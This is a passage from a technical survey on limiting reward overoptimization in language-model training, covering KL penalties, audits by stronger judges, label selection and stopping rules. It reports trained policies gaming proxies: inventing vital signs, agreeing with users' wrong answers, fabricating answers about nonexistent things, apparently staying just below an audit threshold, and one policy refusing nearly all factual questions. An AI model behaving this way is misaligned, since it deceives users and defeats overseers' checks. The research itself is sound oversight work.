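*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) raised β on data with added noise to test whether stronger KL regularization could make up for the noise. It generally did not, and it sometimes lowered performance at summarizing Reddit posts.

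This is to be expected, because random flips already shrink DPO's target margins and a larger β shrinks them further. The theory of Aouad and colleagues is consistent with this, since their ceiling has no noise term.

Neither result refutes λ = c/ρ, because that rule applies to a reward whose scale the team has already corrected for flips, and it sets a penalty on divergence, which their bound does not. But the results are evidence against simply raising β whenever annotators disagree. Caution is more justified when annotators share a bias, because those errors depend on the content of the response and distort reward gaps without shrinking them. The simulated annotators in these experiments had no such bias relative to the gold reward, so the experiments can't show how much a shared bias should increase λ.

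### Does the penalty itself protect?

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have. At the same KL, penalized runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings, and the better results from reference resets show that the path a policy takes can matter. Still, the main protection seems to come from limiting the distance, so a team that would rather stop early than tune λ may lose little.

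In DPO, the KL penalty is only implicit and can fail to limit distance from the reference policy at all. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. One label prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third. Suppose the reference produces the three responses 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy that writes the third response 99% of the time and the other two equally often is 3.8 nats from the reference, but its loss is the same as the reference's, whatever β is. An explicit KL penalty would rule this policy out unless the proxy gave the third response a high score. In a toy text-generation task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

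A penalty also doesn't have to apply to every sample. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators and penalized only the roughly 10% of samples whose rewards looked least trustworthy. They found these by comparing each sample's rank under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. This was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method also resets the reference during training. Like other ensemble methods, it misses flaws that all the reward models share.

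### Does more data permit more movement?

More data lets the policy move further, but only a little further if the data comes from the same source. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by 2.3 nats. A separate analysis by Huang and colleagues suggests a similar rate. When coverage is unknown, they set the χ² coefficient in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The largest factor by which the policy can raise a response's probability then grows roughly as √n, so the allowed KL divergence grows as half of log n. Ten times the data therefore adds about 1.2 nats, which matches the growth that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee when the pairs are well chosen.

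In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training proxy reward models for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons led to the same gold reward as training for one, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

New labels on the policy's own responses could do much more. Gao and colleagues consider a team that pauses several times during training to collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy. They assume that a and b stay the same in each round and that distances d add up across rounds. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, k rounds then multiply the best distance by k and the best KL by k², so two rounds would move a peak at 7.4 nats to about 30 nats. They did not test this, and the assumptions must fail at some point because the formula breaks down for very short rounds. New labels also do not remove a bias that the annotators share.

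## Checking the setting against a small set of fresh ratings

A few hundred new human ratings can help a team find where its own proxy stops being useful, which can't be determined from simulations with a known gold reward. The new ratings are no closer to true labels than the original ones, but they show whether people give higher ratings to responses with higher proxy scores. They therefore pick up the reward model's own mistakes as well as the annotators' mistakes.

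Ratings of the reference model's responses can reveal a bad proxy before training starts, but they provide little evidence about policies that move far from that model. People have to rate the trained policy's responses to get that evidence, and a reliable result takes more comparisons than most teams collect.

### Forecasting the gain before training

PACE, short for Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion, forecasts how much human ratings will rise as a policy begins to favor higher proxy scores. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start from a few hundred calibration items, such as responses from the reference model. The proxy scores each item, and at least two people rate it. Let g be an item's average human rating, ḡ the mean of g over all items, and z the proxy score after subtracting its mean and dividing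 by its standard deviation. The method computes two numbers:

$$A = \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}[(g-\bar g)\,z], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[(g-\bar g)\,z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[(g-\bar g)\,z]\;\mathbb{E}[z^3]$$

The forecast gain in average rating at a KL divergence of d nats is then

$$\text{gain}(d) \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

(Here d is the divergence itself, not its square root as in Gao and colleagues' formulas.)

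To derive the forecast, let t be the proxy's standard deviation divided by λ. When t is small, multiplying each item's probability by e^(r̂/λ) raises the average rating by about t E[(g − ḡ)z] + ½t² E[(g − ḡ)z²]. The divergence is about t²/2 + t³ E[z³]/3. We get A and B by solving for t in terms of d and substituting the result into the expression for the rating gain.

A is positive when higher-scoring items get higher ratings. In the normal model, B is zero and A√d is the gold gain derived earlier. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off. This happens when items with extreme scores have below-average ratings, or when a few very high scores increase the KL needed for the same shift.

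As an invented example, suppose 300 responses, rated from 1 to 5, give E[(g − ḡ)z] = 0.30, E[(g − ḡ)z²] = −0.10 and E[z³] = 0.5. Then A is 0.42 and B is −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20. The forecast gain is 0.04 rating points at 0.01 nats and 0.11 points at 0.10 nats. If the average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of A is about 0.07.

The KL budget read off this curve depends almost entirely on B, which is hard to estimate. Suppose c is 0.05 rating points per nat. Maximizing A√d + Bd − cd then gives a best budget of 0.72 nats. If B were zero, the best budget would be 18 nats, which corresponds to λ = 0.17 for a standardized proxy. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, between 25% and 53% of the 95% intervals for B included zero, depending on the dataset.

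### Testing the forecasts

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on existing datasets of news summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT) and short stories (OpenMEVA), in which several people had rated the same items. They used one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the gold reward. In another test, they used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy for human ratings of the summaries. They computed A and B from 30% of the items and forecast the gain from reweighting the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits.

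The table gives the average error of each forecast at 0.10 nats, in each dataset's own rating units. The "reliability only" forecast uses the variances of the proxy and the ratings but not the covariance between them, which amounts to treating all proxy error as independent noise.

| | Summaries | Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
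| Error of A√d + Bd | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Error of A√d alone | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Error, reliability only | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

With GPT-4o as the proxy, the reliability-only forecast was off by more than twice the actual gain. The researchers also shuffled a proxy's scores among the items, which destroyed any link with quality. The reliability-only forecast still predicted a large gain, while A fell to about zero. A team estimating ρ for the rule λ = c/ρ should therefore measure how the proxy varies with human ratings rather than infer ρ from how consistent the scores look.

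Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of ratings against proxy scores, did about as well as the two-term formula on the same data, so a team needs the ratings but not that particular formula. Rating 300 items twice takes 600 judgments, which a team can reuse for any proxy that scores the same items. The second rating reduces noise, especially in B, where a second expert rating of the summaries cut the average error from 0.062 to 0.043. The method requires ratings on a scale, so the team with 20,000 comparisons could not apply it to its existing data.

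### From 0.10 nats to an ordinary training run

Choi and colleagues checked the forecast only up to 0.10 nats. Even picking the better of two samples moves a policy 0.19 nats if no scores tie.

Actual training also captured only part of the forecast gain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DPO at β = 0.1 on 968 pairs labeled by a reward model, and used a separate reward model in place of human raters. They kept ten checkpoints, from three random seeds, that had moved 0.10 nats or less on average. At a mean divergence of 0.04 nats, the gain was 0.021, against a forecast of 0.038. The ideal policy at the same divergence would have gained 0.042, so the forecast was close to the maximum possible, and DPO achieved about half of that maximum. The researchers estimated DPO's gain without rating new text, by reweighting 32 existing responses per prompt according to how much training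 had changed their probabilities.

Ordinary runs go far beyond the range in which Choi and colleagues checked PACE. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning at λ = 0.005. After 600 steps the policies were between 112 and 261 nats from their starting models, over a thousand times that range. At 112 nats, the forecast in the invented example above would be a fall of 18 points on a five-point scale, which is impossible. A team can use PACE to reject a proxy whose A is near zero or negative, or to help choose between proxies, but not to set the budget for a run of ordinary length.

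### Auditing samples during training

A team can monitor a longer training run by having a better judge score some of the policy's responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is, and it never uses the panel's verdicts for training. The panel and the training judge see the same responses and scoring criteria, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

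Wang and colleagues scored 10% of training samples in this way, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that gold reward did not match. If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and gold reward by 1.2, the share is 40%. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, while gold reward leveled off around step 370. Gold reward hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In a single run with λ lowered to 0.001, gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at λ = 0.01 and 0.05.

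Wang and colleagues also let the gold scores affect training. In these runs, they audited each sample with probability p and replaced an audited sample's proxy reward with its gold reward. If the proxy had overrated the sample by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty of F times the excess. Suppose the proxy gives a response 3 points, the gold reward is 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. The excess is 1.5 points, so the reward is −6.5 with F = 5 and −29 with F = 20. They kept p × F at 1 so that the expected penalty for a given excess stayed the same as audits became more frequent.

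Each run produced about 307,000 samples. Two judge models from an unrelated family compared the final policy's answers with the starting model's, because gold reward was no longer a neutral measure.

| Audits | Gold scores used | Win rate | Proxy gain unmatched by gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% of samples, F = 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5%, no fine | 15,400 | 68.0% | 37% |
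| 5%, F = 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20%, F = 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All samples, no fine | 307,200 | 75.7% | −26% |

The last figure is negative because gold reward rose more than the proxy. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, which let a few samples dominate each update. The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in p (95% interval: 1.6 to 6.5 points).

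The targeted audits checked a response whenever the proxy scored it much higher than another reward model did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting model's responses, but it caught 8.2% over training because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, targeted and random audits raised the win rate by about the same amount. Targeted auditing also produced a slight excess of responses just below the threshold, as if the policy were learning to stay below it, but the difference from random auditing was not statistically clear.

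Even the scheme that used the fewest gold scores needed about 6,000, so in practice the auditor has to be a stronger model, with people checking that model on a few hundred responses. Auditing suspicious responses at a higher rate than others distorts a simple average. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses look suspicious and deserve a rating of 2, while the rest deserve a 4. If the team audits all the suspicious ones and 1,000 of the others, the simple average is 3.0, although the true average is 3.8. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) corrects this by weighting each audited item by the inverse of its chance of being chosen, so in this example each audited ordinary response counts nine times.

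### Choosing which responses to label

When the budget covers only a handful of labels, where they come from matters a great deal. To catch the rare responses that a judge overrates, Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling. The team uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains against the corrected score. If r is gold reward, r̃ the corrected score and q the distribution from which the labeled responses come, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most

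$$\frac{C}{2\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}_q(r - \tilde r)$$

Here C is the largest ratio, over all responses and all policies that training might produce, of the policy's probability of a response to q's. If the trained policy might often write a response that q almost never produces, C is huge and the guarantee is useless.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that one choice of q minimizes the worst-case C. This q samples each response in proportion to the highest probability it could reach if the judge's error were as large as the team thinks plausible. Suppose a policy trained against the current judge gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, λ is 0.25, and the judge could be off by one point. An extra point would multiply the second answer's odds by e⁴, raising its probability to 86%, while the first answer could reach 99.8%. The second answer therefore gets 46% of the labels rather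 than 10%.

In the main experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, but such notes were rare before training. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians and labeled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring criteria. When the eight notes came from ordinary sampling of the untrained model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 DPO updates. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training. After training, it was 0.563 with ordinary sampling and 0.658 with envelope sampling.

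A second experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimizing for a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error to 37.7%. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and over 14,000 from the untrained model. A team would not pay to label the same answer twice, so counting distinct labels gives a fairer comparison. After 58 distinct labels, the error was 19.4% with envelope sampling and 36.9% without.

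The method requires training a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, which takes compute but no human time. The team with 20,000 comparisons should collect new labels on responses from such a policy, including its less common ones.

### How many comparisons a check needs

Suppose a policy used to win 55% of comparisons with the reference model, and the team wants to know whether its win rate has fallen to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the 55% is known exactly, the required number is

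$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45} + 0.842\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 614$$

In practice the 55% is also an estimate, so the team needs about 1,230 comparisons for each of the two checkpoints, or nearly 2,500 in total. It can avoid most of these by comparing the checkpoints directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that ties with the reference should win 45% of comparisons against one that beats the reference 55% of the time, and distinguishing 45% from 50% takes about 620 comparisons.

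With 300 comparisons, the same test would miss the fall almost half the time. The Wilson interval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for win rates, runs from 49% to 61% when a policy wins 165 of 300. A sample of this size can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more.

Noisy raters further increase the number of labels needed. If 20% of their labels are flipped at random, a true win rate of 45% appears as 47%, and the direct comparison needs about 1,700 labels. Repeated checks also require more labels. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Reducing the risk to 0.5% per check nearly doubles the sample needed without label noise, to about 1,170.

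Lee (2026) finds in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that most comparisons in large preference datasets involve margins too small for the usual number of judgments to detect. Lee argues that inconclusive results often reflect too few ratings rather than equal models. When all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, optimizing how ratings are allocated among them helps little, so the team can spread them in proportion to how often each kind is used.

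### A stopping rule

Human comparisons are too expensive to run every few training steps, but they can be infrequent. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a KL budget that is off by a factor of two reduces the true reward only slightly, so the team can save checkpoints at 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats and ask people to compare each one with the checkpoint before it.

At each checkpoint it should log:

- KL divergence per response from the original reference model, even if training resets the reference;
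- the proxy reward and a stronger judge's score on the same held-out prompts;
- the win rate against the previous checkpoint, with its interval;
- average response length, since a change in length is a common way to raise the proxy.

The penalty per nat of divergence, c, determines the win rate a later checkpoint needs to justify the extra movement. At c = 0.05 noise scales per nat, moving from 4 to 8 nats adds a penalty of 0.2 noise scales, so the later checkpoint must win 55% of comparisons to break even. Moving from 2 to 4 nats requires 52.5%, and moving from 8 to 16 requires 60%. If the later checkpoint wins only half the time, the extra movement gained nothing and the team should keep the earlier one. For the step from 4 to 8 nats, a cutoff of 52.5% over 620 comparisons has about an 11% chance of rejecting a checkpoint whose true win rate is 55%, and about the same chance of accepting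 one whose true win rate is 50%. A cautious team can set the cutoff higher.

The stronger judge can help detect overoptimization between these checks. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimization. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss leveled off, did worse. One stopped far too many healthy runs, and the other caught only half as many overoptimizing runs as *EvalStop*. Nobody has tested *EvalStop* on real training runs yet.

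If the proxy reward keeps rising but the fresh ratings do not, the team should first check that it had enough comparisons to detect a gain. If it did, it should return to the last checkpoint where the ratings improved enough to justify the added divergence, and use that checkpoint's KL as the limit. Rerunning with a larger λ would probably give a similar result, since Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended mainly on KL distance from the initial policy.

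To get further gains, the team has to improve the proxy. It can look for pairs of responses that the better judge scores equally but the proxy scores very differently. Wang and colleagues examined 228 such pairs and found that the responses the proxy scored higher tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Labeling more responses of those kinds and retraining the reward model on them gives the next run a better chance of success. Generic fixes can make results worse. In the same study, a length penalty lowered the win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%, and taking the lower score of two reward models lowered it to 61.4%.

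### When the new raters share a bias

Fresh ratings cannot reveal a bias that the new raters share with the original annotators. In SummEval, crowdworkers and experts both rated whether summaries were factually consistent with the article. Agreement, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.50 among the crowdworkers and 0.90 among the experts, but only 0.23 when the two groups were combined. A team that hired more crowdworkers would have found them reasonably consistent without learning that experts disagreed with them. Part of any fresh sample should therefore come from a different pool of raters.

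Some faults can be detected without relying on raters' preferences. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist, where the only honest answer is that the model cannot verify them. Training against one proxy raised the share of invented answers from 83% to 97%, even though the judges preferred the trained policy to its starting model in two-thirds of ordinary comparisons. Training against another proxy made the policies avoid factual questions, and one policy left 98% of them unanswered. A few hundred such questions take almost no compute to run at every checkpoint.
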